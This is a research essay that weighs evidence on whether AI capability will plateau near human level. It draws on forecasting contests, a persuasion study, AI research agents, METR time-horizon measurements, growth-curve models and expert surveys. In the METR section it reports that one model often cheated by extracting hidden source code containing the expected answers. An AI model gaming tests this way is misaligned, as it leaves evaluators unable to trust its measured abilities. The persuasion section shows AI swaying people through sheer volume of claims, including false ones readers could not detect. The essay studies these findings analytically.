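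In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen attributes AI's parity with human forecasters to its speed and capacity, and considers its judgement generally worse than ours. An AI agent can do in half an hour the research that would take the forecaster a week. Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels. An agent can do analysis that people often don't have time for and have to replace with judgement. Speed must also help in the Metaculus Cup, because a program can revise all its forecasts whenever news breaks.

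If this explanation is right, the advantage should run out once an agent has read everything relevant, and further progress would have to come from better judgement. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test of judgement that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on American interest-rate decisions. The AI only matched the market, on which it relied heavily. In September 2025 the superforecasters were correctly certain of a cut, while the market put the chance in the low 90s in percentage terms. Their certainty improved on the market's Brier score by less than 0.01 for that decision, and a few such cases aren't enough to distinguish good judgement from boldness.

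People also keep an advantage on some less familiar kinds of question, such as conditional questions like how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still consider them worse than top superforecasters. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that people also forecast better over periods of years, though AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously. Governments most need help with these kinds of question, which also give developers the least feedback.

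### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion shows a much clearer lead for AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

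The human persuaders included ordinary people from an online panel and roughly the top tenth of competitors in a persuasion tournament. They also included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

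| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The elite debaters did 3.6 points better than ordinary people, and the AI did 4.6 points better than the debaters, which is a large lead by comparison. The lead was not due to a few weak opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the persuasiveness of 275 individuals in the first two experiments, and none was clearly more persuasive than the AI.

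To find the source of the lead, the researchers brought back 43 of the debaters for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters improved by one point, which could have been chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points. Debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached group fell to zero, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

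When restricted to the same speed and length, the AI was about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. The rest of its advantage came from volume. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across groups of people and versions of the AI, the average number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims explained less, 75 per cent, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

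This challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed rarely matters outside tasks like chess. Political argument isn't usually considered a test of speed, yet speed seems to account for the AI's whole lead. A defender of their view could reply that the format favoured the AI, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with prepared paragraphs would do better than a debater typing from scratch, though the worker would still have to choose the right one each time.

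A low ceiling may exist anyway, because people can read only a limited amount in one conversation. A conversation with the unrestricted AI lasted about 6.5 turns, so it contained roughly 1,900 words from the AI. Reading those words at a typical speed of 240 a minute takes about eight minutes, and the conversations usually lasted 14. Tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, added about four points. Tripling it again would require much longer conversations or much faster reading.

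The effects had also faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving the AI ahead by 1.5 points. The human persuaders' remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect.

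None of this tests the exact prediction, which concerned persuading people to act against their own interests. People lose nothing by changing an opinion in a survey and very little by giving part of a £1 bonus to charity, and many donate willingly. An AI that raises three times as much as a canvasser might still be unable to talk a clerk into handing over a company's passwords. Hackenburg and colleagues add that their persuaders were strangers to the participants and communicated only in writing, so the lead may not extend to a friend, a doctor or a salesperson talking in person. But the prediction rested on the broader idea that trained people are near the limit of persuasion, and these results contradict that idea for written conversations with strangers.

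### Mathematics and research

AI's lead over people may be largest in mathematics. If OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is correct, an AI system settled a question that specialists had failed to resolve for more than twenty years. But even several correct proofs would not show how reliable the system is, because that depends on how many problems it tried and failed to solve. They also would not show whether the system chose its ideas better than a mathematician would or just tried far more of them.

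Narayanan and Kapoor took part in a study of less structured research, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The study gave AI agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

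One paper received a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The researchers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

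The agents' problems began when those ideas failed. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within its first 14 hours, using experiments too small to justify the decision. It had about 110 hours left, but instead of trying something new, it wrote a paper arguing that none of the six could work. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap". Both agents had access to AI reviewers, which identified many of the same flaws as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats, and both finished with more than half their $3,000 unspent.

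Here speed and breadth did not make up for poor judgement. Kirgis and colleagues think more time would have produced longer papers with the same faults. They repeated one project with another system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw most of the same problems, although this agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days.

The study covers only two research questions. The reviewers had spent months on their own approaches and knew that an AI had written the papers. The paper discloses that some core members of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself to runaway superintelligence. The grades compare the agents' work with the standard of a top conference. No human team attempted the work in the same six days, so the grades do not show that the agents were worse than people working under the same limits. The researchers plan to repeat the study with more papers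 and newer models. Two earlier attempts with the model's reasoning turned off had produced even worse papers, so performance was already improving when these papers were graded.

### Comparing the margins

One way to compare leads across tasks is to divide the AI's lead over experts by the experts' lead over ordinary people:

M = (AI − expert) / (expert − ordinary person)

For persuasion by text, M is 4.6/3.6, or about 1.3, and close to zero when the AI has to write as briefly and slowly as a person. For forecasting, Astral Codex Ten estimated in July 2026 that the best AI systems scored about 31 and top professionals 36, with the average person at 0. That makes M about −0.14, though the Cup result suggests it has since moved closer to zero. M depends on the scale used, so these figures are only a rough guide. Mathematics and research have no comparable scale, but M would be well above zero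 for mathematics if the October proofs are correct. Judging by the two rejected papers, it is below zero for open-ended AI research.

Forecasting is the only one of these tasks where the results look much as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, but it is also the one where AI was improving fastest against a fixed human standard. The rise from −20 to −1.25 in about a year doesn't show where scores will level off. If the bots are still level with the Pros after several more tournaments, with better models and more computing power, a ceiling near human ability will be a much better explanation than the timing of the comparison.

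In their September 2025 guide to the essay "AI as Normal Technology", which predates these contests, Narayanan and Kapoor also defend their view by arguing that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so better technical design can't remove them. A bank may ignore an excellent forecast because its managers don't trust it or its regulator won't accept it. This may well be true, but it concerns how much difference a capable system would make, and the system's own ability could still be far above any person's.

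The disagreement is then about which tasks are typical. Reeves shares their doubts about forecasting and expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at it. But in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he rejects their general view. They think people are near the limit at most tasks, with chess and mathematics as exceptions, whereas he thinks forecasting is the exception. If he is right, even a decade of ties between AI and humans in forecasting tournaments would be weak evidence about how far AI could surpass people in engineering or medicine.

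## Whether progress curves reveal where they will flatten

Extending a rising line of scores, such as the forecasting bots' climb from −20 to −1.25, is not a reliable way to predict where it will level off, because the early part of a logistic curve contains almost no information about its ceiling.

Suppose two systems both start at a capability of 1, with an initial growth rate, k, of 1 a year. One has a ceiling, K, of 100 and the other a ceiling of 10,000. For a system that starts at 1, the logistic equation gives

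A(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−kt))

After two years, the first system is at about 6.9 and the second at about 7.4. If human level is 50, the first will level off at twice human level and the second at 200 times, but a 7 per cent measurement error is enough to hide the difference between them at two years. The second takes about 4.6 years to reach twice the first's level, and by then the first has already reached human level.

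The ceiling, K, affects the curve only by slowing it. When capability is A, proportional growth is lower than k by the fraction A/K. After two years, that fraction is 7 per cent for the first system and less than 0.1 per cent for the second. Estimating K requires detecting this small slowdown and ruling out other causes. In AI, k changes whenever companies spend more on computing or find a better training method, so a 7 per cent change in growth could have many causes.

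### How METR measures progress

The best-known chart of AI progress comes from METR. It plots each model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits the curve

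p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, p is the agent's chance of success, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, an agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and a third of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and the agent usually finishes much faster than the person did. A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do any four hours of a programmer's job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and the people METR paid had no more background knowledge than a new employee. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that such tasks are unrealistic and the human sample is small and biased.

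The measure is useful for the plateau question because it has no maximum. METR's first study, in 2025, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023.

### A plateau that did not arrive

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that this growth might already be slowing. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where absolute growth stops speeding up, fell on 6 June 2025.

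One paper fits a logistic curve to METR's time horizons and puts the inflection two months before GPT-5 came out. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that passes near it has to flatten below about four and a half hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon it now puts at about 12 hours.

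That one result is less decisive than it looks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives it a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. METR had also moved to its larger task set, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55 per cent longer. If the fitted ceiling rose by the same proportion, it would be about seven hours, still inside the interval. By May, however, METR's chart had reached 16 hours with Claude Mythos Preview, and a seven-hour ceiling is hard to reconcile with both models' results.

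Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which capability is the product of two parts, each following its own sigmoid. One is the base model, which learns from text. The other is reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in writing before answering, which companies began to train for directly in 2024. In their fit, the base part passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning part would pass its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

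Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they had few data points, used more adjustable parameters than METR did, and judged every curve on the same data they had used to fit it. METR fitted its exponential by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so being off by a factor of two counts equally for a 2019 model and a 2025 model. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid by minimising errors in the horizon itself, so the last few models almost entirely determine the fit. They then scored both curves by errors in the horizon itself. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, which they accept is also plausible. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but they repeat in the abstract that they are not offering a rigorous forecast.

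METR had already warned that when the data cover only the left side of a logistic curve, small differences in them can "yield wildly different asymptotes", which is the basic reason to distrust such fits.

### When a test runs out

Most tests have a maximum score, so scores level off even if the ability being tested keeps improving at the same rate. Suppose an AI's horizon doubles every four months indefinitely, and a test consists entirely of one-hour tasks. With β at 1 in METR's formula, a system with a horizon of seven and a half minutes scores 11 per cent. The score rises to 50 per cent after one year, 89 per cent after two and 98.5 per cent after three, following an exact logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent.

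Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why long-term forecasting is hard. In 2013, a forecaster could have estimated speech-recognition scores for 2015 from the trend, but nothing in that trend indicated that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016. When AI systems master one test, researchers write a harder one, and the scores on the two aren't comparable. METR's measure puts easy and hard tests on the same scale, so METR could draw a single line from 2019 onwards.

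But METR's tasks can also become too easy. To set upper and lower limits on a model's ability, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR struggled to put an upper limit on Claude Opus 4.6's horizon because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Since May 2026, METR's page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

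The June result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how unreliable these estimates can be. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. It considered none of these figures robust. Scores on an exam that has become too easy level off near 100 per cent, whereas a horizon estimated from tasks that have become too easy could take almost any value.

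In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) compares the time horizon to an engineer's "mean time between failures". If a system fails once in 100 hours, then once in 1,000, and then never, its mean time between failures goes to infinity, but its reliability only reaches 100 per cent. An infinite time horizon would likewise mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR uses. The system might still be unable to learn on the job, and another system might solve much harder problems.

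How fast the time horizon appears to grow also depends on the required success rate. Metavert's figures give GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a horizon of 5.9 hours at 50 per cent success, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a horizon of 12 hours. At 80 per cent success, their horizons are 66 and 70 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled in two months by the first standard but hardly moved by the second, though both pairs of figures have wide error margins. Marcus, a sceptic about language models, adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement at 80 per cent success.

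Doublings of the time horizon do not all require the same amount of improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. According to Lee, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in 2023 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had one of 40 minutes in late 2024, so most of that tenfold rise was in the easier range. Each doubling since then has probably required more improvement than the doublings before it.

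In November 2026, METR published new measurements that include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. That counts against a bend in the curve in mid-2026, at least for work that a computer can check. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations that the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

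Records of real work support the same conclusion. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. By that estimate, the 50 per cent horizon for OpenAI's own research is about two to four hours, well below the 12 hours that METR gives for a model released in February. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between such records and extrapolations of METR's chart is growing. But the success rate in OpenAI's estimate doubled in seven months, so it doesn't show a plateau either.

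### Betting on how long a trend will last

A curve's age may be some guide to when it will flatten, even if the curve doesn't show where its ceiling is. Scott Alexander argues this in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026). He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens but thinks this is unlikely to happen just when someone writes a paper about it. His examples of premature predictions include United Nations forecasts that falling birth rates would soon level off, yearly forecasts that the growth of solar power was about to stall, and the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted.

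Alexander recommends Lindy's Law to anyone who has no model of what drives a trend. Under this rule, a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, so the trend was seven years old in 2026. He gives a 22 per cent chance that it will end within another two years.

The figure follows from the assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. If the trend will last T years in all, the fraction of its life that has already passed is 7/T, and under this assumption it is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The trend ends within two more years if T is less than 9, which means that 7/T is more than 7/9. The chance of that is

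1 − 7/9 = 2/9 ≈ 22 per cent

In the same way, there is an even chance that T is more than 14, which gives the trend another seven years or more.

If horizons double every four months, two more years of growth would multiply them by 64, taking a 12-hour horizon to 768 hours, or about 19 working weeks. Alexander's figures imply a 78 per cent chance of at least that much growth, but only on the kinds of task that METR measures.

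The result depends heavily on when the trend began, which the rule does not determine. Alexander also mentions 2017 as a possible start, which lowers the chance of an end within two years to 2/11, or 18 per cent. If the relevant trend is the training of reasoning models, which began with o1-preview in September 2024, it was about 20 months old when he wrote, and the chance rises to 55 per cent.

We are also probably not observing AI at a random moment. Alexander illustrates the rule with a traveller who passes a geyser and reads on a sign when it last erupted. The traveller's arrival has nothing to do with when the geyser erupts, but people start to ask about an AI plateau when a new model disappoints them or the costs become alarming.

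The same formula also gives a 10 per cent chance that the trend will last another 63 years, since 7/70 is 0.1. At one doubling every four months, horizons would then grow by a factor of about 10⁵⁷, and nobody should give that even a 10 per cent chance. Anyone who knows the physical limits on computing, or how fast spending on it has been growing, can make a better forecast than Lindy's Law, which uses only the trend's age.

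The American space programme shows how much it helps to know about spending. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, recounts that NASA's share of the federal budget rose tenfold in three years and then fourfold in the next four. It halved within five more years and never recovered. A chart of achievements in space up to 1969 would have given no warning of this, but someone who asked how long the budget could keep growing might have expected a slowdown. AI training has relied on a similar surge in spending. Carlini puts the cost of the most expensive language-model training run at tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and tens of millions five years later.

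Alexander's examples are also all cases where people predicted a plateau too early, but the opposite mistake is just as easy to find. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if growth continued on its existing pattern. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would instead flatten at around 11 billion by 2100.

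Alexander offers 22 per cent as the default for people who reject the detailed forecasts, without claiming that it is the best available estimate. He asks anyone who is more confident of an early plateau to explain what will cause it. This is reasonable, and it applies equally to anyone who is confident that the trend will continue.

### One method after another

The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, each with its own limit. A sigmoid fitted to the record in the propeller era might have given a good estimate of how fast propeller aircraft could go, but it would have been useless for predicting how fast jets could fly. Extending a line through all the generations would have overestimated later speeds, because the trend could only have continued with a successor to the ramjet, and nobody had enough reason to pay for one.

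Language models have already gone through one such handover. In 2024 many people thought that the models had levelled off at about the standard of GPT-4. Then reasoning models arrived and progress resumed, although spending more on base models still brought little improvement. Carlini notes that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, a few months after its first reasoning model, was only slightly better than GPT-4 on most measures. A curve fitted only to base models could therefore have predicted their progress correctly and still badly underestimated the progress of AI as a whole.

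The earlier formula for successive curves added the methods, but Ge and colleagues multiply them, because training a model to reason helps little unless the base model is good. Multiplying raises the ceiling. Two methods that can each improve a system tenfold improve it a hundredfold together, and a third such method makes that a thousandfold. While several methods are improving at once, their growth rates add up, so the total rate falls as each one flattens and drops to zero after the last. To keep growth exponential, researchers have to keep finding methods as valuable as reasoning was.

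Gains from overlapping methods can look like one steady rise, which makes the first method's plateau hard to see even in retrospect. A smooth line from 2019 to 2026 shows only that researchers found new methods before progress stalled. It is weak evidence about how far today's methods will go if researchers find no more.

An engineer could calculate a ramjet's top speed from physics, but no comparable theory exists for language models. Carlini observes that the models have passed one proposed limit after another. He still believes that something fundamental will stop exponential growth, but says he has no idea what it will be.

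### When AI does the research

Up to now people have done most of the work of finding new methods. If AI systems take it over, each generation could speed up the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Ord examines the most explosive forms it could take. Economists often model it as

dA/dt = kAʳ

where r measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is more than 1, the growth rate itself rises, and capability reaches infinity at a finite date. With r at 2, k at 0.5 and a starting level of 1, capability is 2 after one year, 4 after a year and a half, 8 after a year and three-quarters, and infinite after two years.

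Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Like an exponential, the steep curve could fit the data very closely until capability nears some upper bound, and then fit worse and worse. The model would still be useful, because even a short period of accuracy could cover an enormous range of capability.

This makes the plateau even harder to locate than in the two-curve problem. A simple way to add a ceiling, K, is to multiply the right-hand side by (1 − A/K). With ceilings of 100 and 10,000 again, and human level at 50, the two systems are at 3.8 and 4.0 after a year and a half. The system with the higher ceiling passes human level a few months later and reaches 5,000 about 15 days after that. The other passes human level about a month after the first, then slows down. Even explosive growth up to human level would not show which ceiling applied, and there would be very little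 time to find out.

Ord also argues that growth this steep is less likely than the equation suggests, because the equation treats improvement as continuous. In reality, improvement comes in rounds, in which an AI system designs, trains and tests its successor. He calls the time for one round the *generation time*. Each round adds a finite gain, so capability could become infinite by a fixed date only if generation times shrank fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit in before then.

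He thinks the generation time is very unlikely to fall that far. Some improvements take seconds, such as rewriting the instructions and tools around a model, but these probably run out quickly if the model stays the same. A better way of training a model takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. If each round takes at least three months and improves the system by half, growth can't exceed about fivefold a year.

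On this basis Ord describes an explosion in stages. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers achieve and accelerates as AI shortens each round. It then settles into a faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally flattens as capability nears a ceiling. The possible ceilings he lists range from the limits of intelligence itself down to those of silicon chips, neural networks and training data. The process might also stall early because of a weakness in the AI that began it. An explosion could therefore end anywhere on the scale, and Ord warns against assuming that it would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself.

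There is some evidence that the acceleration has begun. METR examined internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks and reported in November 2026 that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8; summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. It saw no sign of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR wasn't confident of this. METR also said that its index might exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

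Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's team disagreed about some of the conclusions. Even if the doubling of speed is real, it brings the plateau sooner but doesn't show how high it is.

### When research gets harder

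The philosopher David Thorstad argues that self-improvement would slow down long before machines became vastly more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, even if they were better than human ones, because it comes from the problems left to solve.

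Thorstad adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement. Suppose an AI designs a successor that is 50 per cent more capable, and each later gain is nine-tenths of the one before, so the next two are 45 per cent and 40.5 per cent. Capability then levels off at about 87 times its starting point. If the first gain is only 10 per cent, capability levels off at 2.7 times its starting point. If the process starts at human level, the same rate of decline gives a plateau far above human ability or fairly close to it, depending on the size of the first gain.

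Thorstad also denies that more computing brings proportionally more intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling.

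Chess and Go are weaker evidence for diminishing returns than they appear, because a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Ord adds that there may be no fact about which scale is right. Whichever scale is used, each further step in research still takes more work than the last.

A stronger reply is that the number of researchers could grow as the problems get harder. Ord sets out a version of this that other researchers have built on work by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the efficiency with which AI systems use computing, and C the amount of computing they have, so that the AI workforce is C × A. Progress is then

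dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

where δ is the productivity of each researcher, λ measures how much it helps to add researchers who work at the same time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With C fixed, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent on A is 1.2 and growth is faster than exponential, even though every new idea is harder to find than the last. If β is 0.8, the exponent is 0.8 and capability grows roughly as the fifth power of time, which is slower than any exponential.

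Thorstad is right that an explosion requires more than a clever first machine, but research getting harder doesn't rule one out. Whether one happens depends on two numbers that nobody has measured well for AI research. Thorstad fairly complains that Chalmers supports a claim about many rounds of self-improvement with a single example from the early days of computing. The complaint applies to both sides, because Ord's mathematics shows that returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

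The formula has no plateau for any value of β. Ord notes that this follows from its simple form, and that slightly more flexible equations level off easily. Thorstad's evidence on drugs, crops and chips shows rising costs in fields that were still advancing, so it is better evidence for slow growth than for a low ceiling. AI could improve far more slowly than its enthusiasts expect and still end up far above human level.

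## What surveyed experts expect

Most surveys of AI researchers cover when machines will match people, but not what happens afterwards. A researcher who expects human-level AI in 2030 could think it will then stall or go far beyond human ability, and so could one who expects it in 2080. A few surveys have included direct questions about how far AI will progress beyond human level.

AI Impacts has run the most surveys on this question, polling researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its questions concern *high-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI, which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2022 and 2023 editions. One question asked respondents to suppose that HLMI existed and estimate how likely AI was to be "vastly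 better than humans at all professions" two years later and thirty years later (wording from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). In 2023 the median answers were 10 per cent for two years and 60 per cent for thirty.

Respondents also answered a question about a dramatic rise, for example tenfold, in the rate of global technological improvement over the same two periods. In another question, they rated how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be "broadly correct". According to the argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, they will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and within five years this feedback loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of ...".

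| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vastly better AI within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Vastly better AI within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Much faster technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Much faster technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Explosion argument broadly correct | about even | about even | about even |
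| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Total respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |

AI Impacts gave most questions to only part of each sample, so fewer people answered each one than the totals suggest. Even so, expectations about what would follow HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, while its expected date moved 14 years earlier. Researchers may have a settled view of the gap, or they may give round numbers when a question is hard to think about.

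AI Impacts collected answers for a fourth edition in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The date for HLMI moved again, to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Neither that article nor AI Impacts' announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, gives a figure for what follows HLMI. AI Impacts may still have asked the question, but the comparison has to stop at 2023.

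### Earlier surveys

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports an earlier survey, from 2012 and 2013, that also asked about two and thirty years. It set a lower bar for human level, defining it as a machine that could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. The survey asked 170 respondents how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions once they reached that level. The median answers were 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within thirty.

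That 75 per cent partly reflects who replied. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and this group typically expected human-level AI sooner than the others. Only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI, and their medians of 5 and 50 per cent were much closer to what AI Impacts found in 2016.

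In 2016, Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. They could choose within 10 years, in 10 to 25 years, in more than 25 years, or never. A quarter of the 80 who replied chose "never". Unlike a thirty-year probability, that answer bears directly on whether there is a permanent ceiling. However, Etzioni did not ask whether the obstacle would be reaching human level or going beyond it.

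### Forecasters and the expert panel

Metaculus users forecast the time between the first "weak" AGI and the first superintelligent AI in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021). The median was 42 months in November 2024, 33 months in October 2025 and 28 months on 26 October 2026, when Metaculus showed forecasts from 357 people. The middle half of the latest combined forecast runs from about 8 months to nearly ten years. In that forecast, the chance of superintelligence within two years of weak AGI is a little under one half, far above the 10 per cent that AI Impacts' respondents gave to their survey's two-year question.

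The milestones differ, however, and the forecasts don't fit together well. In the same October list, the median date for weak AGI was September 2027. Adding 28 months puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first *general* AI system, November 2030. Medians from different groups of forecasters need not add up, but this mismatch is a reason to treat the 28 months as a rough guess.

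The spread of the forecast may be more informative than its median. In November 2024, forecasters put a 10.7 per cent chance on a gap of more than 50 years. This is about the closest any of these sources comes to a probability for a lasting plateau below superintelligence. A related question by Barnett, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, concerns a superintelligent "oracle". Its median forecast was 20 months in December 2024, with a 16 per cent chance of more than 30 years. By October 2025 the median had risen to 22 months, so the forecasts have not all moved towards a shorter gap.

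The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel offers only indirect evidence about where AI capability might level off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. This finding concerns how soon superintelligence will arrive, not whether progress will stop short of it. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026, also covers the timing of AGI and of a "rapid progress" scenario.

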